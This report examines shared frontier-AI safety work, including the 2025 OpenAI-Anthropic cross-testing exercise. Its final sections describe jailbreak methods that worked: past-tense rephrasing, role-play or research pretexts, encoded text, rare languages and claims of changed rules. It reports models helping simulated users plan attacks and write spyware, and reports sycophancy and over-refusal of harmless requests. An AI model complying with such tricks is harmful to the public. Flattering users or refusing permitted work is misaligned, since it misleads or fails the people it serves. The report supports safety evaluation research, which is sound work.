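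### Choosing safeguards in biology

A lab can adapt most of these steps to biology. For the last step, it can use the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), which sorts safeguards into five groups by what they do.

Some safeguards limit what the model knows, for instance by removing dangerous material from its training data. Others shape how it behaves, mainly by training it to refuse. A third group detects misuse and intervenes, and a fourth controls who can use which abilities. The last group helps defenders outside the company, such as firms that make DNA to order and check the orders for dangerous sequences. The Forum also describes each safeguard's drawbacks. For example, filtering training data can remove knowledge that people need to develop vaccines.

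The most informative part is a set of marks showing how widely members had adopted each safeguard. As of July 2025, only refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs appeared in all six frameworks. Data filtering, specially trained classifiers and staged release appeared in some. The Forum marked identity checks on users as experimental or proposed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now vet users for trusted access, so this part of the guidance is out of date.

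The Forum recommends several layers of safeguards that fail for different reasons. If two filters each miss one harmful request in ten and their failures are unrelated, about one harmful request in a hundred gets past both. If the same jailbreak defeats both filters, the second adds almost no protection. The advice is sensible, but the Forum does not rank the safeguards or recommend a particular combination. It also leaves undecided whether a model should always refuse openly, because a refusal may prompt an attacker to change tactics and become harder to spot.

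In July 2026 the Forum addressed a newer problem, AI agents that operate specialised biological tools. These tools are AI models and programs that, for instance, predict what a genetic change will do, and using them usually requires expertise in both biology and computing. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an agent could supply some of that expertise and so lower the barrier for non-experts. It could also increase the maximum possible harm by helping skilled people design something they otherwise couldn't. This second risk is in the area where the members' thresholds have the least in common.

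A lab that tested only its own model could miss both risks, because they come from combining an agent with tools. The Forum therefore recommends testing agents and tools together. It also cites RAND experiments suggesting that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough, since an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. The lab would also need controls on the agent, such as extra authorisation and human review for the riskiest work. It would need to monitor the programs the agent runs and the data it uses, because a system designed to check conversations might not detect problems there. The Forum does not propose a threshold for an agent and a tool working together.

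### Tests in languages other than English

Most tests of dangerous ability are in English, but attackers may use any language. The Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) addresses this gap for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and for advanced cyber risks. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and few include weapons or serious cyberattacks.

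The best evidence that this matters comes from a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which government testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently the weakest tested, especially outside English. The testers also used an AI model to grade the answers, and its grades differed markedly from human experts' grades in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu. A lab that relies on automated grading could believe its safeguards work in a language where they do not. The exercise tested general safety, so it does not show how much dangerous biological or cyber help a model would give.

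Uplift can vary by language. The Forum recommends measuring it against what a user could find by searching the web in their own language. If there is little technical material in that language, the same answer from a model may help the user more than it would help an English speaker. What counts as dangerous help also depends on the country, because some countries have weaker controls on biological materials.

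No lab can test everything in 7,000 languages, so the Forum proposes full testing for a few priority languages, basic testing for some others and a minimum level of safety for the rest. Jailbreak tests should cover more languages, because an attacker can pick one that few customers use. Testers are hard to find because each test needs someone fluent in the language and someone who understands the weapons or the attack, and export controls may limit who is allowed to see the questions. Sensitive material could also leak through any translator or translation service. The Forum suggests that government institutes could help with staff and secure facilities.

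### What a lab should publish about its tests

Publishing the results of an AI model's biological safety evaluation lets outsiders check a lab's claims, but it may also point attackers to useful information. The Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sets out three levels of disclosure.

The public level includes the research question, the general method, the participants' backgrounds, the main findings and the study's limitations. Full threat models and detailed methods are shared only with trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. Specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets stay with the developer and the few others who need them to make a decision. The Forum allows exceptions. For instance, a report should normally name the model, but not if that would point attackers to a serious weakness.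 A lab may share a weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

Experts disagreed about how much a lab should reveal of the techniques it used to bring out a model's full ability. Many wanted this information to be public, with good reason, because a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. Because there was too little agreement, the Forum put the details in the middle level. Some also argued that a lab should disclose more when it claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, since a lab may use such a claim to justify weaker safeguards, and the details are less likely to help an attacker.

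*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the other two left out. Secrecy is not an obvious reason for these differences, because if one lab can safely publish a detail about its method, its competitors can usually publish the same detail about theirs. However, the reports appeared soon after the Forum's brief, so they are weak evidence of whether it influenced labs' reporting.

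### How three labs' thresholds compare

The table below compares the main thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as the Forum recorded them in May 2025 for biology and January 2026 for cyber. For OpenAI it uses the High level, one step below Critical.

| Part of the threshold | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | How results could differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology: who gets help | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic science or engineering background | People with few resources | All cover novices, but Google DeepMind's wording could also cover a trained biologist with little money |
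| Biology: the comparison | Tools available in 2021 | Online resources from 2023 | Not stated | The same help looks larger against an older baseline |
| Biology: the result | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Obtaining, producing or deploying a weapon | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties | Help with a single stage could count for Anthropic but not for Google DeepMind |
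| Cyber | Automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automating the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Automation that does limited damage could count for OpenAI alone |

The choice of baseline can change how much uplift a model appears to offer. OpenAI compares its models with what was available in 2021, before ChatGPT, when no chatbots were widely used. A model that explains laboratory methods well could offer a great deal of uplift by that standard, but less compared with what people could find online in 2023. Amazon compares its models with whatever is publicly available at the time, so each new model may look only slightly more dangerous than existing tools, even as the total help that people can get keeps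 growing. A fixed year avoids this problem but becomes less realistic as time passes. The Forum explains the case for each approach but does not settle on one.

A model that could break into the networks of moderately well-defended small businesses by itself, but could not do much damage, would probably reach OpenAI's High level for cyber risk, which is about removing the limits on how many operations an attacker can run. For the model to reach Google DeepMind's threshold, the company would also have to expect severe harm, and Anthropic's wording requires the attacks to be sophisticated and destructive. The three companies could therefore agree on every test result and still put the model in different categories, with different safeguards.

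Some of this wording has changed. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, though the lower one still concerns novices. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework too. OpenAI was still using the framework's Critical level when it classified Astra in September.

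### How much the guidance changes

The guidance binds nobody. The Forum says that its list of biological safeguards is not prescriptive, and the Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a general report on testing, is a "field-wide perspective" and not a description of any one organisation's methods. A reader therefore cannot assume that a particular member does what the documents recommend, and an auditor would have little to check. (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body, which has its own section below.)

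The guidance also omits the numbers that would matter most: how much better novices must do before uplift is significant, how many people a trial needs, and what share of jailbreaks a safeguard must stop. Some caution is reasonable, because tests go out of date quickly and a poor number could give false reassurance. But the labs' own policies are often vague too, and guidance that collects what they have in common will have some of the same gaps. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, says that OpenAI's document has almost nothing about the tests themselves and that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities.

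It is hard to tell whether any lab has changed its practice because of this work. The briefs on biology and languages and the cyber report do not name a member that did. The consensus on biological thresholds came from frameworks that the companies had already published, so the labs' practice shaped the guidance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers of protection much like those the Forum recommends, but layered defence is a standard idea in security and OpenAI could have got it elsewhere. Meserole (2026) told Congress that the Forum had "pioneered novel risk management practices and standards", but "standards" is too strong a word because the documents set no requirements that a company could fail to meet.

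OpenAI's statements suggest that the shared work has not gone far enough. In September 2026 it called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. The Forum's documents leave both largely open. By December OpenAI was saying that it had chosen to pause training and testing of its most capable models without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. That remark was about safety and security in general, not biological or cyber thresholds, but OpenAI had been a member of the Forum since helping to found it more than three years earlier.

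The documents are probably most useful to a company writing its first framework, because they provide threat scenarios, tests and safeguards that would otherwise take a long time to assemble. They are less helpful on what to do when a safeguard is expensive. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A competitor could spend less on monitoring without breaking any rule in the Forum's guidance.

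## Jointly funded research on whether AI helps novices in biology

The Forum's members broadly agree that a model becomes dangerous in biology when it gives novices significant help, but they do not say in their guidance how much help is significant or how much existing models give. Measuring that help directly requires a laboratory trial with human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe earlier hands-on studies as rare and very small or short. Their trial, which the Forum helped fund, is the largest published so far.

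The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year, according to a post by one of its co-authors for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Any of the Forum's six members could have afforded it alone. METR considers the shortage of skilled staff, particularly people who can organise such a study, a bigger obstacle than money. Six separate trials would have competed for the same few people. Most of the costs are fixed, so once a team has recruited its participants, it can give them another company's model at little extra cost.

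Labs also have reason to work together because a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, which is too short to run an eight-week trial each time. Four new leading models came out during this trial. A shared trial on its own schedule can't clear a particular model for release, but it can show all the labs whether their quicker pre-release tests reliably predict what people can do in a laboratory.

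### The AI Safety Fund

The labs also share the cost of research through the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023. The fund totals more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from four philanthropic partners: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Forum does not say how much each gave, so outsiders cannot tell what share the labs paid.

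At first an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund. The AI Safety Fund's *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, a call for proposals from November 2024, limited each project to one year and $600,000, and promised that applicants critical of the funders could still win grants. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum answers to a board of company representatives, which makes the fund's independence harder to believe in than it was under Meridian.

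In April 2024, Meridian announced the AI Safety Fund's first round of grants and invited researchers to apply for money to develop new ways to test models' abilities and risks. The Forum promised in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* to make the results public. The fund has since supported two sets of biological test questions. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many with photographs, on practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, from June 2025, safety teams, regulators and academic researchers could already use the virology test, but the bacterial one still had to pass a review for information hazards.

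The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 more projects, which were chosen from over 100 proposals and had received more than $5 million in total. In biology, the California Institute of Technology is working on ways to detect proteins that imitate known threats, Faculty AI is automating attempts to find biological risks in models, and SecureBio is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. FutureHouse is developing benchmarks for AI-designed experiments.

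Three grants went to cyber projects. The University of Illinois is assessing agents that can operate a computer. Morgan State University is comparing how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and Nemesys Insights is running an uplift study on "ICS", presumably industrial control systems. The last two could be especially useful because the labs have published very few studies of how much models help people with cyber tasks.

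The December announcement gives the projects' titles but no findings or individual amounts. It came about 13 months after the call for proposals, which is a long time when the models under study may be out of date within months, although some grantees may have received their money earlier. The fund's grant to FAR.AI is one sign that it tolerates critics, because FAR.AI's July 2026 test found many jailbreaks for a model made by Google, one of the contributors. There is no indication that the fund paid for that test.

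### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were novices, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not a random sample of the public.

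An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos, databases and textbooks, but the organisers blocked AI tools. The 77 people in the model group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Before learning which group they were in, all participants received four hours of training in using AI models.

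Over eight weeks, each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers replaced anything dangerous with harmless material and kept the steps separate, so nobody could assemble the results into a pathogen. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to find a method, work out which equipment to use, and choose the right supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

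Before the trial began, Active Site registered its main measure of success, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. In the model group, 5.2% did so, compared with 6.6% in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also gives the success rates for each task.

| Task, in general terms | Internet only | Internet and models |
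|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes accurately (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive and growing (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models helped most with growing cells. People with access to them succeeded about six days sooner on average, and among those who attended nearly every session, the difference in success was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the model group got further at 21 of them. The exception was the last step of the DNA task, for which the models often recommended the wrong materials.

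Participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without came to think a model would have helped them more. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better than the participants did, since 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment is one of the more useful things a novice could show a model.

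### What the numbers allow one to conclude

Only nine people completed the core tasks, the trial's main measure, with four in the model group and five in the internet group. If one more person in the model group had finished, the two groups' completion rates would have been almost identical. Active Site had expected far more people to finish, about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group. With so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the sequence. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

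Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62.

Suppose 20% of novices would succeed at some task with the internet alone. At the central estimate of 1.42, about 28% would succeed with AI. The figure would be about 52% at the top of the interval and about 15% at the bottom, where AI would have made novices less likely to succeed, perhaps by giving confident but wrong advice. The interval includes 1, which means no effect, so the trial cannot rule out that the models were useless. But the analysis gives about an 86% chance that they helped at least slightly.

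The upper end of the estimated range is more useful for judging risk. It makes a very large effect on a typical task, such as a fivefold increase in success, unlikely, at least for novices with mid-2025 models and eight weeks to work, but it does not rule out a doubling. If a lab considered a doubling "significant", neither the lab nor its critics could use this trial to show whether its models were above or below that threshold.

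The estimate also deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished. Researchers who choose a method late can, even without meaning to, pick one that gives a more interesting answer. But the other statistical models they tried gave similar overall estimates, and they published their code, so the figure is unlikely to depend on the choice of model.

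These figures don't measure the probability that a novice could make a weapon. The trial made the tasks easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and by simplifying some of the work. But it made them harder by limiting participants to eight weeks, whereas an attacker could keep trying for longer. It therefore isn't clear whether the results overstate or understate what a novice could do outside the trial.

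Even so, the result surprised most experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The virologists' median predictions were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. They may have underestimated how hard their routine work is for a beginner.

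The forecasters changed their view of the danger only slightly after learning the result. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and 30 did not change their estimate. That seems sensible, given the trial's wide interval.

### Who paid for the trial and who had a say in it

The Forum, the biosecurity non-profit Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The labs contributed only indirectly, as members of the Forum, and the paper lists none of them as a separate funder. Hong and colleagues attribute the grant to the Forum itself, so it is unclear whether that money came from the AI Safety Fund.

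According to Hong and colleagues, staff from all six of the Forum's member labs also helped with the trial's design and operations. The researchers say they consulted the funders on aspects of the design, but that the funders had no authority over it. None of the researchers lists an AI lab as their employer.

The ten-person advisory board included Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, and a representative of Sentinel Bio. The board assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorised their release. Such a review is reasonable when results could be an information hazard. But if a trial had found dangerous uplift, its results might have been published later, in less detail or not at all, and the public would have seen only reassuring results. The registered plan and blind assessment protect this trial's result from bias, but they can't prevent selective publication.

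This is the same trial that the Forum announced in June 2025, two weeks before it began, and there does not seem to be a second one. A September 2026 Financial Times article on the labs' biological safety work, also carried by The Irish Times, mentions neither the Forum nor a particular laboratory study, and the experts it quotes discuss such studies only in general terms. Active Site intends to repeat its trial, but no results from a repeat with 2026 models appear to be public.

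### The same question on a computer

A second study, also from February 2026, had much more worrying results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks related to biosecurity. "In silico" means done entirely on a computer. Most of the researchers were from SecureBio or Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers.

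Ten participants had no scientific background. They answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet, so the researchers could compare each person's results with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each worked under only one of these conditions, usually on a single long task. The longest allowed up to 13 hours. As in the laboratory trial, participants could use several leading models and compare their answers.

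Novices answered about 5% of the questions correctly with the internet alone and more than 17% with AI models. The study describes this as being 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, which compare correct answers with incorrect ones, so 5% correct is odds of 5 to 95. The share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high with models, which is still a large effect, and the whole interval for the odds ratio lies well above 1, the value that would mean no difference.

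On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Expert virologists who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2%. The researchers had expert scores for three other question sets, and novices with models beat the experts on two of them. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison does not show that the novices had become better virologists.

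The one exception among the eight was a long virology design task, on which the two groups did about equally well. The researchers had given everyone the most important published paper on the subject, and they suggest that this removed much of the models' advantage. If they are right, models help largely by finding the right source for someone who doesn't know where to look. However, this result is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help with it.

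Zhang and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. Nearly 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, but they may not have been blocked at all, because a safeguard that blocks requests for a weapon might rightly allow a difficult exam question. The study does show that safeguards did little to stop novices from getting help with dual-use questions of this kind.

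### Why the two results can both be right

The tasks explain the difference better than the age of the models does, since both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. When a model can answer a test question correctly, a novice only needs to copy the answer. Participants would often have scored higher if they had copied more. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model working alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%.

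Even with a correct answer from the model, a novice in a laboratory still has to do the work by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough for the model to help. Biologists call this skill tacit knowledge, because people learn it by doing and find it hard to put into words. Zhang and colleagues write that AI may be lowering the barrier that tacit knowledge creates, but a study done on a computer can hardly measure whether it does.

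The two studies also measure success differently. In the computer study, every correct answer raised the score. The laboratory trial's main measure counted people as successful only if they completed all three hard tasks. A model that helps someone through most of the steps can therefore look very useful by one measure and useless by the other. The laboratory trial also found that people with models got further at nearly every step, which fits well with the computer study.

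Together, the two results suggest that written tests exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner at the bench, but that a model can already supply much of the knowledge a beginner lacks. Knowledge may be the main obstacle for people who already have some laboratory skill, but neither study included them. METR calls for work on trials of expert teams to begin soon, because these trials will be harder to design and to recruit for.

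### What the age of the models means

Newer models were already replacing those used in the laboratory trial by the time it appeared. SecureBio has since tested some of the newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on three kinds of computer-based task used in working with viral DNA. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that every model tested beat the median PhD biologist on all three. All the tasks required programming, the biologists' weakest area. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Claude Fable 5 "can now outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks".

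The trial is therefore not good evidence that current models give novices little help. They probably help more than the 2025 models did, because they make fewer mistakes and people have had more practice with them. How much more is unknown. Written tests don't settle it, because the 2025 models also scored very well on them, and experts who expected that to carry over to the laboratory were wrong.

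Laboratory robots could also help novices by reducing the manual skill they need. Lack of skill was part of what held the trial's participants back. In June 2025 SecureBio had an OpenAI model write the instructions for a laboratory robot, while a human assistant set up the materials and sent the model photographs and error messages. All three attempts at a routine DNA procedure worked.

The internet group's results will go out of date more slowly than the rest of the trial because they show how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about for years. The forecasters said they would put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.7%, about twice their original estimate, if a repeat found that 25% of people with models could complete the core tasks while the internet group stayed near 5%. They do not expect this soon. Their median forecast for the model group is 7% in a 2026 repeat and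 11% in 2030.

METR recommends repeating such trials about every six months. That could work for a model that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. It would not work for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it.

### SecureBio as a shared supplier

The labs also cooperate by buying from the same specialists, and in biology the most prominent is SecureBio. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who run SecureBio and its AI team, write in *2025 in Review* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in documents about their models or risk policies. SecureBio licenses tests to several labs and has assessed models for them before release. Its work therefore reaches xAI (now SpaceXAI), which does not receive the Forum's warnings.

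The Virology Capabilities Test is its best-known product. On troubleshooting questions matched to each virologist's speciality, o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. That result caused much of the alarm, and the laboratory trial was designed to check whether it was justified. Virologists normally consult colleagues, so a lone expert is a modest standard. Open Philanthropy recommended a $37,000 grant to find out how a group of experts would do on the same test, according to Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025).

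SecureBio has also supplied several labs with training datasets and with lists of dangerous biological topics, which the labs use to filter the text their models learn from. If the filter works, the model never learns the dangerous material, so a jailbreak can extract less. Without a common supplier, each lab would have to employ its own virologists to write such a list, or ask a rival for one.

When labs use the same supplier, their results are easier to compare and fewer people see dangerous questions, but the labs may also share blind spots. SecureBio supplied at least five of the eight question sets in the computer study, and its staff helped design the laboratory trial. One of them, Jasper Götting, sat on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough to count in part of the analysis. He and his colleagues are well qualified for this work, but if they have misjudged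 which skills matter, the error could affect several labs' decisions at once. SecureBio earns money from companies whose models it assesses, though it also has grants from the Forum and philanthropists and contracts with the US government and the EU.

The filtering lists are especially hard for outsiders to evaluate. Mueller and Donoughe don't say which labs used them or how much they reduced the models' dangerous knowledge, and SecureBio could hardly publish the lists, because an attacker might use them as a guide. If a lab filtered its data with SecureBio's list and then checked the result with SecureBio's test, the model could also look safer than it is, because the same people would have decided what to remove and what to ask about. Questions from a different supplier would be a fairer check.

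## The 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) presents Anthropic's results, and a parallel report (OpenAI, 2025) presents OpenAI's. The companies shared their results with each other before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. Most of the tests concerned alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but both companies also looked at misuse.

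### Models, access and blind spots

Anthropic tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also ran the tests on its own models for comparison.

Each company tested the other's models through the public API, the interface developers use to connect their software to a model. Both companies relaxed some of the external filters that would have interrupted the tests, but left their models' refusal training in place. Testers could therefore send almost any request and read the reply, but could not look inside the model. Anthropic also could not see the private reasoning text of OpenAI's models, which ruled out some of its usual tests. OpenAI, by contrast, quotes passages of Opus 4's reasoning in its report.

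Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of conversations. The software did not work with o3-pro at all, so Anthropic left that model out. Both companies warn against reading their results as a precise ranking.

### Willingness to help with weapons and attacks

For its main misuse test, Anthropic had a version of Claude Opus 4 play the user. This "auditor" started from 250 short instructions describing situations likely to cause trouble, and then improvised. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. A second copy of Claude scored each conversation, and in nearly all cases nothing identified the model being tested.

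GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were the most willing to help with harmful requests. They often complied with clearly harmful ones when the auditor gave them a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions for a model) that encouraged cooperation. Bowman and colleagues saw models help simulated users look for nuclear material on the dark web, plan terrorist attacks on sporting events and dams, and develop spyware. Some requests took several attempts or a thin excuse, such as a claim to be doing research, but in most cases a direct request was enough.

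Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things, but it often gave less help and required a more elaborate excuse for the request. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious. o3's caution also led it to refuse harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. These refusals were most common in areas such as ordinary cybersecurity work.

Anthropic also ran a different automated auditor, which chose its own lines of attack, 50 times on each of the six models. It obtained harmful material from all of them, mostly by presenting requests as education, role-play or fiction. GPT-4.1 described how to turn a pathogen into a weapon for a user who claimed to be studying countermeasures, and Opus 4 wrote an attack tool for a user who claimed to have permission to test a network. OpenAI's models were somewhat easier to misuse overall, and o3 did no better than the Claude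 models, though it had done better in the other test.

These tests measure how willing a model is to help, not how much uplift it provides. Bowman and colleagues describe the advice as usually quite detailed, but they did not set out to estimate whether anyone could have used it to carry out an attack.

### Resistance to jailbreaks

OpenAI asked the models 60 forbidden questions from the StrongREJECT benchmark, each in about 20 disguised versions, such as a translation into another language or a version with distracting instructions added. An automated grader rated how harmful each answer was. The main score covers only the most harmful tenth of the attempts, so a model that resisted 19 of the 20 versions of every question but gave a fully harmful answer to the remaining one would score only about 0.5 out of 1.

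All four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and the two Claude models) were generally robust, though each failed at least a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI staff who read a large selection of the apparent failures concluded that grading errors caused most of the gap. The grader often marked answers as harmful when the model had politely declined or steered the user towards something legal, and the Claude models gave such answers more often than OpenAI's models.

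| Model | Anthropic's main misuse test | OpenAI's jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Often helped, usually after a direct request | Clearly weaker than the others |
| o4-mini | More willing to help than o3 | Generally robust |
| o3 | Cautious, with the most needless refusals | Generally robust; failed mainly on encoded text, some rare languages and combined attacks |
| Claude Opus 4 | Helped in many of the same cases as the GPT models, but resisted more | Generally robust; weakest when a request was put in the past tense |
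| Claude Sonnet 4 | About as cautious as o3 | Generally robust; same weakness as Opus 4 |

In the past-tense trick, the user asks how people used to do something harmful instead of asking how to do it. OpenAI also found that the Claude models sometimes resisted requests in rare languages only because they had not understood them. This protection would disappear as the models improved.

The jailbreak results provide little evidence about biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI chose the 60 questions to cover what its own policies forbid, and its published examples involve topics such as promoting racism and deceiving a health inspector. The finding on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is the best supported in the exercise, because the two companies reached it with tests they had built separately. OpenAI had also already reported that these models were easier to jailbreak.

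Bowman and colleagues found no severely misaligned model from either company, but every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, being too ready to flatter or agree with the user. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios designed to tempt models into deception, each 100 times, and saw almost no difference between the two companies' models. When asked factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered far more often and made more mistakes.

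### What a rival can find

A lab tends to test for the failures it has already thought of, and it trains its models with those same failures in mind. A competitor has different concerns, so it may test for failures the lab missed. Bowman and colleagues argue that designing test scenarios involves so many choices that no single team can explore them all.

In one of its smaller tests, OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor who guides a student without revealing the answer, then tried to persuade it to reveal the answer. The two best performers, o3 and Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off, failed in different ways. Appeals to authority or kindness, such as an urgent exam deadline, were more likely to work on o3, while claims that the rules had just changed were more likely to work on Sonnet 4. If either company had tested only for its own model's usual weakness, it would have missed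 the other model's.

Running a test on an unfamiliar model can also expose faults in the test. OpenAI's grader had trouble with nuanced refusals from every model, but the problem was easier to see with Claude, which gave more of them.

Tests by a rival lab are less useful for deciding whose model is safer. OpenAI's testers had found some of their prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models, then reused those prompts on the Claude models. Claude did well, as OpenAI expected, because nobody had searched for the prompts that would work best against it.

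It is hard to say whether the exercise made any model safer. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its own existing research priorities, and that GPT-5 was much better at resisting misuse. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse in Claude Opus 4.1. Neither company named a specific change it had made because of the other's results, and GPT-5 came out in early August, only about a month after the testing ended.

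The companies could already test each other's models without the agreement. All the models were sold through an API, and Anthropic had published tests of OpenAI's models in a separate study. The agreement added the relaxed filters and the chance to compare findings before publication.

### Why the results do not describe ChatGPT or Claude

When someone asks ChatGPT for help with an attack, extra instructions and safety filters outside the model may also apply. The exercise deliberately left these out. If GPT-4.1 helped the auditor, its training to refuse had failed, and the filters would have had to stop the request. Neither company tested how often they would have done so.

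Anthropic's scores also don't measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because the auditor deliberately tried to elicit misbehaviour and could write system prompts that encouraged harmful answers. Such prompts could also occur outside testing, since a paying developer could write them through OpenAI's API. The developer would still have faced whatever filters OpenAI had relaxed for Anthropic.

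### The dispute over access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, between the tests and the publication of the results, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, according to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025). Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using its programming tool, Claude Code, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its models or use them to develop competing products, according to The Decoder.

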